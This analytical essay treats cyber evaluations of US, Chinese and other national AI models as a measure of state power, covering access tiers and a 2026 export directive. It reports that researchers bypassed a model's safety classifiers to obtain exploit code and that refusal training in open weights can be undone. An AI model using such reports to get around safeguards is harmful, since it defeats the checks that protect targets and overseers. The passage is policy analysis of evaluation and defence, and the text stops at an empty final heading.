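# Comparing the cyber capability of national AI models as a measure of state power

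## What is compared, and what the comparison is meant to show

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on mathematics, science, software engineering, abstract reasoning and computer hacking. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American models. Does this mean the United States is eight months ahead of China in its ability to hack other people's computers?

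Every few months since 2025, testers have given AI models from different countries the same tasks, scored them, and published the difference as a lead or a lag, in points or in months. Officials and newspapers tend to read the result as a difference between the countries. This reading has some appeal for hacking, because a model that can break into a test machine could presumably break into an enemy's. But CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek's lag needs some care even as a comparison of models. Hacking was one of five equally weighted subjects, so it counted for only a fifth of the result, and the lag was about two months on the tests that DeepSeek chose for itself.

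### Open and closed models

Testers mostly compare frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. What a state can do with one depends heavily on whether it is open-weight or closed. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets inside a model, and whoever has them has the model. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. A closed model stays with its developer or an approved host, and outsiders can use it only through a service where the developer can watch for misuse and cut customers off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that nobody can recall weights once they are public, and that new owners can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

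The leading Chinese models have mostly been open-weight and the leading American ones closed, so a comparison of the two countries is usually also a comparison of open and closed models. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, puts the lag at six to seven months. Both estimates compare open models with closed ones, but because the best open-weight model in each case was Chinese, they can easily be misreported as estimates of how far China trails.

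### What an attack consists of

An offensive cyber operation is an unauthorized entry into someone else's computers to spy, steal or do damage. The attackers first study which of the target's machines face the internet, what software they run, and who works there. They can then get in with a stolen password. Otherwise, they look for a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the software, and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the system do what they want.

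Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and exploitation has stages. In one test in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model started from a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and CAISI graded how far it got. Crashing the program, which is all that many flaws allow, earned a little credit. Reading and writing the program's memory at will earned more, followed by controlling which instructions ran next, and then running code of the attacker's choosing.

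A working exploit usually gets the attackers onto a machine other than the one they want. They collect passwords there, give themselves wider permissions and move from computer to computer until they reach the one that holds the data or runs the machinery. Throughout, they try to stay unnoticed and keep a route back in. AISI's simulated break-in at a company has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

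An AI model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone adds software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. This software is usually called a harness, though AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls it a scaffold. In an attack, an operator gives the agent a goal, such as reaching the file server. The model writes a command, the harness runs it on a real computer and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This may repeat several hundred times. The operator may approve each step or leave the agent to run unattended. Either way, someone other than the model has chosen the target, supplied the computers and decided that the attack is worth carrying out.

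### From a score to a state

Using a model's score as a proxy for a state's power involves three kinds of capability. Measured capability is the score a model gets in a stated test under stated conditions. Available capability is the most that the models a state can use could do, whoever built them. State capability is what the state's organisations can achieve with those models against real targets. Testers observe measured capability, and they, or more often their readers, infer the other two.

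Measured capability matches available capability only if the testers picked models that the state can actually use, which may differ from those its companies built. They must also have given each model good enough tools and enough attempts to perform at its best, on tasks that resemble the real work. AISI says that it made no special effort to tune its set-up for open-weight models and so probably underestimated them slightly. Safeguards, the measures that stop harmful use, can also make measured and available capability differ. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with three of the strongest American models, it switched off the American models' service-level safeguards to measure the most they could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the American scores reflect capability that an ordinary customer cannot buy. Whether a government agency can get it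 depends on what the agency has arranged with the developer.

How much available capability becomes state capability depends on factors outside the model. An agency needs people who can direct the agents and judge their output, knowledge of the target, machines to attack from, and permission. Its targets have defenders, whereas AISI's simulated networks have none who respond. The benefit of a model also depends on what the agency could already do. An agency with many exploits of its own may gain little from a model that would greatly help a weaker one. Evaluators call the improvement that a tool brings its user "uplift". In late 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published draft guidance on measuring it.

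Tests do not have to be perfect for a comparison to work. If a test understates both states' models by 15 points, the measured gap between them is still correct. But if it understates the leader by 5 points and the follower by 30, a published lead of 20 points is actually a deficit of 5. The errors must be similar in size for both states, or small compared with the gap, and a tester who has measured only the scores cannot tell whether they are.

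In an invented example, the best model built in the state of Arden solves 70 of 100 hacking tasks, and the best built in the state of Belmar solves 50. But Arden's developer will not let the country's cyber command use its model, so the command uses an older one that solves at most 45. Belmar's model is open-weight, and its cyber service runs it on its own servers and, after months of work on the harness, gets it to solve 60. The service also has 400 trained operators and a stock of passwords from earlier break-ins, while Arden has 40 operators and requires a minister to approve every target. Over a year, Belmar gets into 30 of the foreign networks it wanted to enter, and Arden gets into 6. The published scores correctly showed that Arden had the better model, but not which state would break into more networks.

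### Who makes the comparisons

CAISI has published the most explicit comparisons. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its conversion into CAISI that June. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its documents now use "SI" in place of "AI". Its evaluations up to July 2026 use the name CAISI.

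The centre's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes assessing US and "adversary" systems and "the state of international SI competition". The mandate has the centre lead unclassified evaluations, so the public scores leave out whatever other agencies find in secret. It also has the centre help ensure American dominance of international standards, so the centre is not a neutral scorer. A second opinion is therefore useful, and one is available for GLM-5.2. CAISI matched the model's cyber skill to that of an American model released in February 2026, and AISI matched it to the same model on AISI's shorter tasks.

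Other government agencies and private companies help the centre. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group that includes experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Companies build some of the tests. Scale AI's set of 600 chemistry questions was the first product of its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject, and Scale's head of policy said the firm could build similar tests in any other field officials cared about.

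It is unclear how steadily this work will continue. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that one head of CAISI had lasted four days and the next had lasted three months. He also asked why the centre had been blocked from publishing assessments of models, as press reports said it had been. If those reports are right, a gap in the published series may be unrelated to what Chinese developers released.

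AISI was founded in 2023 and aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It is more reserved about rankings. It presents its trends report as a picture of overall progress and says it does not intend to compare particular models or developers. It also warns that its tests do not capture everything that shapes real-world effects. Still, it worked with CAISI on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Japan, which has its own AI Safety Institute, and Britain both belong to the network in NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. The network's ten members, counting the European Union as one, use it to try to agree on how to test.

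Developers also publish scores on tests they choose. Z.ai, for example, claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model on standard coding tests but reported no cyber results.

### What governments want the number for

The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. If open-weight models will be able to do in six months what the best closed models can do today, banks and hospitals have about six months before anyone can do it without a developer watching. AISI gives this as a reason for measuring the gap. The models' nationality doesn't matter for this purpose, because a criminal in any country can download open-weight models.

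For export policy, the relevant figure is instead how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China partly to slow Chinese developers down, but the lag alone is a poor measure of whether this works. A shrinking lag could mean that the controls leak, that Chinese engineers have found ways around the shortage, or that they have trained their models on the outputs of American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) favours the last explanation, finding in its joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It recommends penalising that extraction and building an American open-weight alternative. An annex deals with Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and the Chinese army's cyber force, a connection between model and state that test scores don't measure.

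The comparison is also meant to show national prestige. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) carried a headline that placed Kimi K3 "significantly below" its American rivals in "hacking power". Khanna's letter cites experts' belief that China is only three to six months behind in frontier AI as an argument for giving CAISI a permanent director.

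### The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation

The clearest case of a test score being treated as a measure of national standing is CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for the centre to study Chinese frontier models. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones through 19 benchmarks, which covered security and political bias as well as skill. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the American lead was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

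Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called CAISI's evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He singled out cyber on social media, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion in *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), which said the United States "appears to be winning — for now". CAISI had tested seven models from three companies, but not what either government could do with them.

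Even as a comparison of models, the result is less a comparison of countries than it sounds. CAISI (2025) later reported the cyber scores for the same models when it evaluated a newer Chinese model. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit publicly known software flaws, and Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions.

| Model | Developer | Weights | CVE-Bench (% solved) | Cybench (% solved) |
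|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Opus 4 | Anthropic (US) | closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | open | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | open | 36.7 | 40.0 |

On CVE-Bench, both closed American models score about 30 points above DeepSeek, which fits Lutnick's description. On Cybench, the American lead comes mostly from GPT-5, which scores about 27 points above Opus 4. Opus 4 scores only 7 points above DeepSeek V3.1, so an American agency with access to Opus 4 but not GPT-5 would have had a much smaller advantage on these puzzles than the headline suggested.

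The results for gpt-oss, an American model, complicate the comparison further. It beat DeepSeek V3.1 on both tests, and anyone in China could download it. By CAISI's cyber scores, it was the strongest model in the evaluation that a Chinese agency could have run on its own machines that September.

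## Listing the models each state can run itself

An estimate of what a state could do with AI should start with a list of every model that its agencies could run on computers they control, including foreign models. A list of only Chinese models would leave out the strongest model that a Chinese agency could run in September 2025 if that model was American. The list includes models that domestic developers have released, though an agency that wants to run a closed model needs the developer to install a copy on its machines. It also includes any stronger models that those developers haven't released, which the state could get only with the developers' help or by ordering them to hand the models over. Finally, it includes open-weight models from any country, which the state can download. Models that an agency can reach only through a foreign company's service go on a separate list, because the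 company can cut the agency off.

### The common floor

Every state with enough hardware can run at least the best open-weight model in the world, so a domestic model adds to its cyber capability only if it is better. Suppose the best open-weight model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and three states each have a domestic model too. Later, a developer somewhere publishes an open-weight model that solves 70.

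| State | Best domestic model | Best model the state can run | Best model after the new release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corin | 35 | 60 | 70 |
| Dova | 55 | 60 | 70 |
| Estmark | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Dova and Corin would both use the downloaded model, so Dova has no lead in practice, even though a ranking of domestic models puts it 20 points ahead. Estmark leads Corin by 40 points in that ranking but by 15 in practice. The new open-weight release reduces that practical lead to 5 points without any work by Corin. In general, if F is the score of the best open-weight model and D is the score of the best domestic model a state can run, the state's effective score is the larger of the two. The gap between two states is max(F, D₁) − max(F, D₂).

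A state that publishes the best open-weight model gains no lead over other states that can run it. This is roughly China's position. When CAISI finds that a closed American model beats an open Chinese one by some margin, that margin is America's lead over every country with the hardware to run the Chinese model. It is America's lead over China only if China has no better private model.

States use each other's models. Recorded Future (2025), an American threat-intelligence company, concluded that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and defence industry had very likely built intelligence tools on foreign models, including Meta's, as well as Chinese ones. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 25 of the model projects in the CNAS index disclose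 which existing model they started from, and 14 of those used Meta's Llama. Projects in five countries, including Egypt, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, used Alibaba's Qwen.

The floor isn't the same for every state. A government may refuse to use a rival's model because it fears hidden flaws, and its floor is then the best open-weight model it trusts. The House Homeland Security Committee, for example, argues that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss. The floor also depends on the task. CNAS describes how the Swiss canton of Ticino further trained Apertus, a Swiss model well below the frontier, to translate confidential documents, which it then did better than one of Meta's Llama models. A state could perhaps do the same for one part of an attack, such as searching a particular kind of industrial software for flaws, and exceed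 the floor on that task with a model that is worse at everything else.

Copies of a published model stay in circulation, so the floor set by published models can't fall, but it could stop rising. CNAS (2026) cites a July Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that included barring public release. American companies may not fill the gap. Meta's AI chief said that the company's new Muse Spark model was not suitable for open release in its current form, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. If Chinese developers stopped publishing too, domestic models would matter much more than they do now.

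### The hardware for one copy

A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, usually graphics processors (GPUs), and the largest models need more than one. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026) explains how to run GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model from Z.ai with 753 billion parameters. The model uses only 40 billion parameters for each token (a word fragment that it reads or writes), but it may need different ones for the next token, so all 753 billion have to stay in memory. NVIDIA's compressed version takes up about 464 gigabytes. One GB300 GPU holds 252 gigabytes, so NVIDIA used two workstations with one GPU each.

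This pair can serve a small team. It produced about 608 tokens a second in total when handling 16 requests at once, but with 32 requests the total fell to 385 and the average request took seven and a half minutes. Yoneda (2026), in *Serving a 754B MoE Model on a Single 8-GPU Node*, reports that a larger server with eight B200 GPUs met all of its speed targets for 90 users of GLM-5.1, an earlier model of about the same size.

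Kimi K3 needs more hardware. Moonshot AI published its weights on 27 July 2026, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists configurations that run one copy on 32 H200 GPUs or 16 of the newer GB200s. The cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s, an older chip, for $64 an hour. If that price held, running a copy day and night would cost about $560,000 a year, a small sum for almost any government. However, this is a discounted price for capacity that the provider can take back, and an intelligence agency would probably want its own machines.

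Training a large model takes far more chips than running one. CNAS records that a group led by SK Telecom used between 1,024 and 1,536 H200s for about 73 days to train A.X K1, a South Korean model with 519 billion parameters. The smaller number of chips could run 32 copies of Kimi K3. So a state that could never build a frontier model may still be able to run one, if it can afford a few dozen chips and American export controls allow the sale. But running thousands of agents at once depends on national computing power.

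NVIDIA's compressed version of GLM-5.3 stores the parameters at lower precision to save memory. Any resulting loss in performance is usually small, but the inventory should record which version the testers scored and which one the agency would run.

### Who has what in late 2026

The United States has the strongest models and the widest choice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make the leading closed models, and CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) ranked their flagship systems ahead of China's in June. American developers also publish open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and the Llama series. These used to determine the minimum capability available to much of the world, but by late 2026 Chinese models did.

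China has at least seven leading developers. *Red Lines* names Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai, though its summary lists Baidu instead of ByteDance. Of their models, the open-weight ones matter most to other countries. According to the House committee, NIST identified Z.ai's newest model in September 2026 as the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks so far. By the rule above, that model then set the minimum cyber capability available to France, Japan and Russia as well as China.

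For other countries, the best survey is the CNAS index, which covers 184 projects in 67 countries. Most of these projects build data centres or give researchers access to computers. About a third involve models, and most governments with a model project adapt an existing open-weight model. As of June 2026, 21 projects had trained a model from scratch. All of these models are far behind the frontier, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is at least 40 times as large as any model below that size. Size is only a rough guide to skill, but a gap this large is hard to overcome.

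France is the strongest of the smaller developers because of Mistral, a company whose open-weight models are among the most common starting points for other governments' projects. South Korea's A.X K1 is large for a national model, but its weights are public under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, so other states, including North Korea, can download it too. The United Arab Emirates has the Falcon series, though Emirati projects also build on Qwen. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index* reports that a market-research firm ranked the region first for "sovereign AI", largely because of Falcon. That ranking measures the maturity of a region's national AI efforts, not how well its models hack.

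Japan and the UAE account for nearly two-thirds of the spending that CNAS could find, although its totals mix announced plans with money already spent. Japan's projects include a cloud computing programme run by its economy ministry, and a state needs computers to make use of the floor. Britain has government programmes for computing, models and data. The country's best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, is in London but belongs to an American company, so a British agency would normally use its models as a customer. Russia has GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, and YandexGPT. For cyber work, neither matters much unless it is better than the Chinese models that Russian agencies can download.

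Few cyber scores have been published for these countries' models. Cybench's first tests in 2024 included one French model, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, but it is too old to be much of a guide to France's capability today. Official testers have concentrated on China. CNAS (2026) counted five CAISI reports between January 2025 and August 2026, all on Chinese open-weight models. The missing scores matter little as long as the models are below the floor, since a state's agencies could use something better. They would become a problem if, for example, Mistral built a model that was unusually good at hacking and licensed it to the French government without publishing it.

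### Models that developers keep to themselves

Public tests compare released models, but a company has a model for some time before releasing it and may never release it. The delay can be a few weeks for testing, or many months if the company is cautious. If the delays differ between countries, the published lag between their models is wrong.

Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January and releases it in June, and a Chinese developer finishes an equally good one in October and releases it in November. The Chinese developer is nine months behind, but testers who go by release dates will publish a lag of five months. The actual lag is the published lag plus the leader's release delay minus the follower's, here five plus five minus one. If the two delays were swapped, the published lag would be four months too long.

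The clearest American case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April 2026. For the next few months, any comparison limited to models on general sale left out an American model with unusual hacking skill. The House committee reports that in September an American developer found Z.ai's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits without help. This puts the lag at about five months on that one skill. The committee takes it as proof that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity, but a difference of one month is weak evidence for that. The five months are also counted from when the public learned of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic must have had it for some time before that.

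Much less is known about Chinese companies. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China may well have private models that are "really, really good", but the article doesn't identify any. *Red Lines* describes Chinese developers as opaque and says that some of the relevant information is classified. It also quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who said in early 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening. His company said it was pushing every chip to its limit just to serve its customers, which would leave it less computing power for a secret model. But a founder who wants better access to chips has some reason to sound pessimistic.

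Chinese companies also publish their models after some delay. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, described their preparations for Kimi K3 a week before Moonshot published the weights, so the model already existed in some form by then. The delay was therefore at least a week, but this is little evidence of how long it usually is. If the Commerce Ministry barred companies from publishing their best models, the delay could become much longer, and foreign testers would find published Chinese models falling further behind even if Chinese developers were catching up.

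An unreleased model belongs in the inventory only if the state can use it. A secret model at DeepSeek would not automatically be on the Chinese army's servers, so the relationship between developers and the state is an important part of China's inventory.

### Chinese developers and the state

The PLA has openly sought commercial models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from Georgetown University's CSET, reviewed three years of PLA purchasing documents and found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of documents with requests for DeepSeek-based tools within six months of 2025. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025).

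The PLA has since sought a wider choice of models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarises the records in the House report, describes a May 2026 request for a system that could use DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on a military network with no internet connection. In a notice dated 10 July, the military asked for DeepSeek in a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". This is the most direct evidence that the PLA wants these models for hacking, but it is a procurement request for a training facility, and the committees did not identify a real operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

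None of this requires a close relationship with the developers. The army can download an open-weight model and hire a contractor to install it, and Georgetown's data suggest that it often buys from ordinary companies. *Red Lines* cites a finding that 70 percent of the organisations that won AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024 were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. Ties to the developers matter for what the army can't download, such as unreleased models, training methods and help from the engineers who built the models.

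Ownership is limited evidence of those ties. *Built and Owned* (2026), by WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese corporate filings, traced the shareholders of several developers through layers of investment funds. Eighteen government bodies together hold 18.1% of Moonshot's main Chinese company, although none is listed as a direct shareholder. Government bodies hold 4.9% of Z.ai, and Tsinghua University holds another 3.5%. A national AI fund holds the state's 0.28% of DeepSeek, reportedly the only outside stake with a vote, and the founder holds 81.6%. WireScreen warns that ownership is not the same as control.

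*Red Lines* argues that the shares hardly matter, because no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the Communist Party. It cites rules from 2022 and 2023 that give the authorities access to models' parameters and training data. If that is right, the state could demand any model a Chinese company has, released or not. It would still have to get the model running in a military unit, and the report acknowledges that practical obstacles slow the army's adoption of civilian technology.

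Z.ai has the best-documented links to the Chinese state. It earns much of its revenue from state-owned companies. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms. The military wanted to run Z.ai's GLM models on an office network as early as October 2024. Seyfferth (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that four of the company's founders worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence.

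According to IANS, the two House committees say in an annex to their November 2026 report that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence and cyber espionage. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company, but do not say what the visitors discussed.

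This is the committees' own account, from a report that their Republican chairmen signed and that argues for restricting Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) notes that the investigation drew partly on classified briefings. The report also has a classified annex, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence is. Even if the visits took place as described, they could have been about anything from a routine purchase to early access to the next GLM model. Only something like early access would add to the list of models the bureau can run, since it could already download the published ones.

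## Establishing who has access to closed models

An agency usually has to use a closed model as a customer, and a company can give its customers very different levels of access. One may get a version that won't help with hacking, another may get the same model without that limit, and a third may be refused access. Access can also change within a day. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, and the company withdrew them from everyone the same day.

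### Grades of access

Most customers use the public service with all its safeguards, which can greatly reduce the capability they get. In Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, separate AI systems called classifiers check for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or attempts to copy the model. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, so a customer who pays for Fable 5 gets Opus 4.8 for most hacking work. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of early sessions never triggered this switch, but a hacker's sessions would mostly be among the rest. In the company's own cyber tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, although nobody in those tests tried to get around them.

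Vetted customers get more. The developer checks who they are and what work they do, and then relaxes some of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply.
- Red Team Access adds exploit writing and authorised break-ins. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people each.
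- Specialized Access allows tests on systems such as power grids and interbank payments, for up to 25 people. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

All of this access is for defence. The rules ban physical damage and mass destruction of data at every tier. A government team that applies for Red Team Access must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance, a condition a spy agency could not truthfully meet if it were breaking into a foreign ministry.

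A government may also get a model with its safeguards off, as CAISI did for its tests, but permission to test a model doesn't include permission to use it in attacks. If a developer did agree to let an intelligence agency use its model that way, the agreement would probably be secret, so an outside comparison should list it as unknown rather than assume it doesn't exist.

Finally, a state may have no authorised access at all. This is officially China's position with the leading American models.

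### Project Glasswing and the two versions of one model

Anthropic moved one line of models through several of these grades in six months. *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out on 7 April who could use Claude Mythos Preview, which the company withheld from general sale. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

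Glasswing gave the model to defenders so that they could fix such flaws before others found them. The 11 launch partners, which included Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, were all based in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Parts of the US government got access too, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

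In June, Anthropic extended the programme abroad, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, subject to security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. Many of the new partners were companies or nonprofits that maintain widely used software, and they were to use the model to find flaws in their own code. Recording that France had Mythos Preview would therefore overstate what French spies could do with it, though leaving out this access would miss a real benefit to French defenders.

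On 9 June Anthropic released a successor under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has the classifiers and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards lifted and went only to Glasswing partners. A hacking score measured with the safeguards off therefore applies to Mythos 5, not Fable 5.

By October, knowing that a user had access to Mythos was no longer enough to establish their level of access, because all three tiers of the verification programme include Mythos models, with different safeguards in each. Existing Glasswing members were due to move to the top tier.

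### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. The letter required the company to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

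The order applied only to foreigners, but Americans lost access too. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users, including those who reached them through other companies. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

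Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the damage. Ordinary customers lost almost no hacking capability, because Fable 5 already passed hacking requests to Opus 4.8. Only customers with Mythos 5, whom Anthropic had vetted as defenders, lost substantial cyber capability.

The government acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this too narrow a finding to justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that, in two weeks of testing, every other model the company tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If that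 is right, the order cut foreigners off from a capability that a Chinese model already offered. However, Anthropic was defending its own product, and AISI had made some progress towards a general way around Fable 5's safeguards in a brief test before launch.

The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Over three weeks, access to what was technically a single model changed as follows:

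| Date in 2026 | Public customers | Approved US organisations | Glasswing partners abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Fable 5 | both versions | both versions |
| 13 June | neither | neither | neither |
| 27 June | neither | Mythos 5 | neither |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | both versions | Fable 5 (talks on Mythos 5 continued on 30 June) |

The Commerce Department could use the same power again if its reading of the law holds. It relied partly on a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown points out that in three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014, the department itself did not treat remote use of software as an export. Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls. One customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

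Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This was a request rather than an order, but the result was much the same for a foreign agency that wanted the model.

### Producer and dependent states

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), both at the University of Surrey, argue from the June directive that access to another country's frontier models is a privilege which that country can revoke within days. They call the United States and China "producer states" and all others "dependent states", to varying degrees. According to figures they cite, the two producers control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and all fifty top-ranked foundation models come from them.

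Companies often lose suppliers, but not usually this quickly, and the supplier can usually do something about it. A producer state can also restore access to only some countries and ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. Attackers can keep using open-weight models and fraudulent accounts, so a dependent state could lose access to the best models for defence while its attackers used models nearly as good.

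Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to closed models with access to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, despite having been allied with the United States for decades. They don't think most countries can build their own frontier models, because training costs rise too fast. They recommend instead that governments negotiate guarantees of access and store open-weight models along with the hardware to run them. They estimate the hardware would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

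One objection is that controls on software are hard to enforce. American limits on exporting encryption had largely collapsed by 2000, and open-weight models spread just as easily. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that a control can do harm for months or years before it fails. They are probably right, but the amount of harm depends on what other models a state can use. By AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, a state without access to closed models is months rather than years behind.

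It would be unwise to plan on AI's hacking ability levelling off and an older model being enough. In tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many attack steps as the best model of eighteen months earlier. In March no public model had finished the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. By July the strongest closed models could finish it in six or seven attempts out of ten.

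June might also have been an exception, since the government reversed itself within three weeks. The paper concedes that it is generalising from one case, but argues that governments tend to reuse tools that they have shown to work. It also cites the new American process for reviewing models before release. The request to OpenAI is some evidence for the paper's view.

The division into producers and dependants is too coarse for comparing states. Britain counts as a dependant, but AISI got to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and most governments get no such access. The argument is also mainly about defence. Renting a foreign model for attack has a further drawback because the company can monitor what the attacker does. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for misuse, so a French or Japanese agency that planned a break-in through Claude would leave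 a record of it with an American company. Even permanent access is therefore worth much less to a foreign attacker than to a foreign defender.

### When a state can't use its own companies' models

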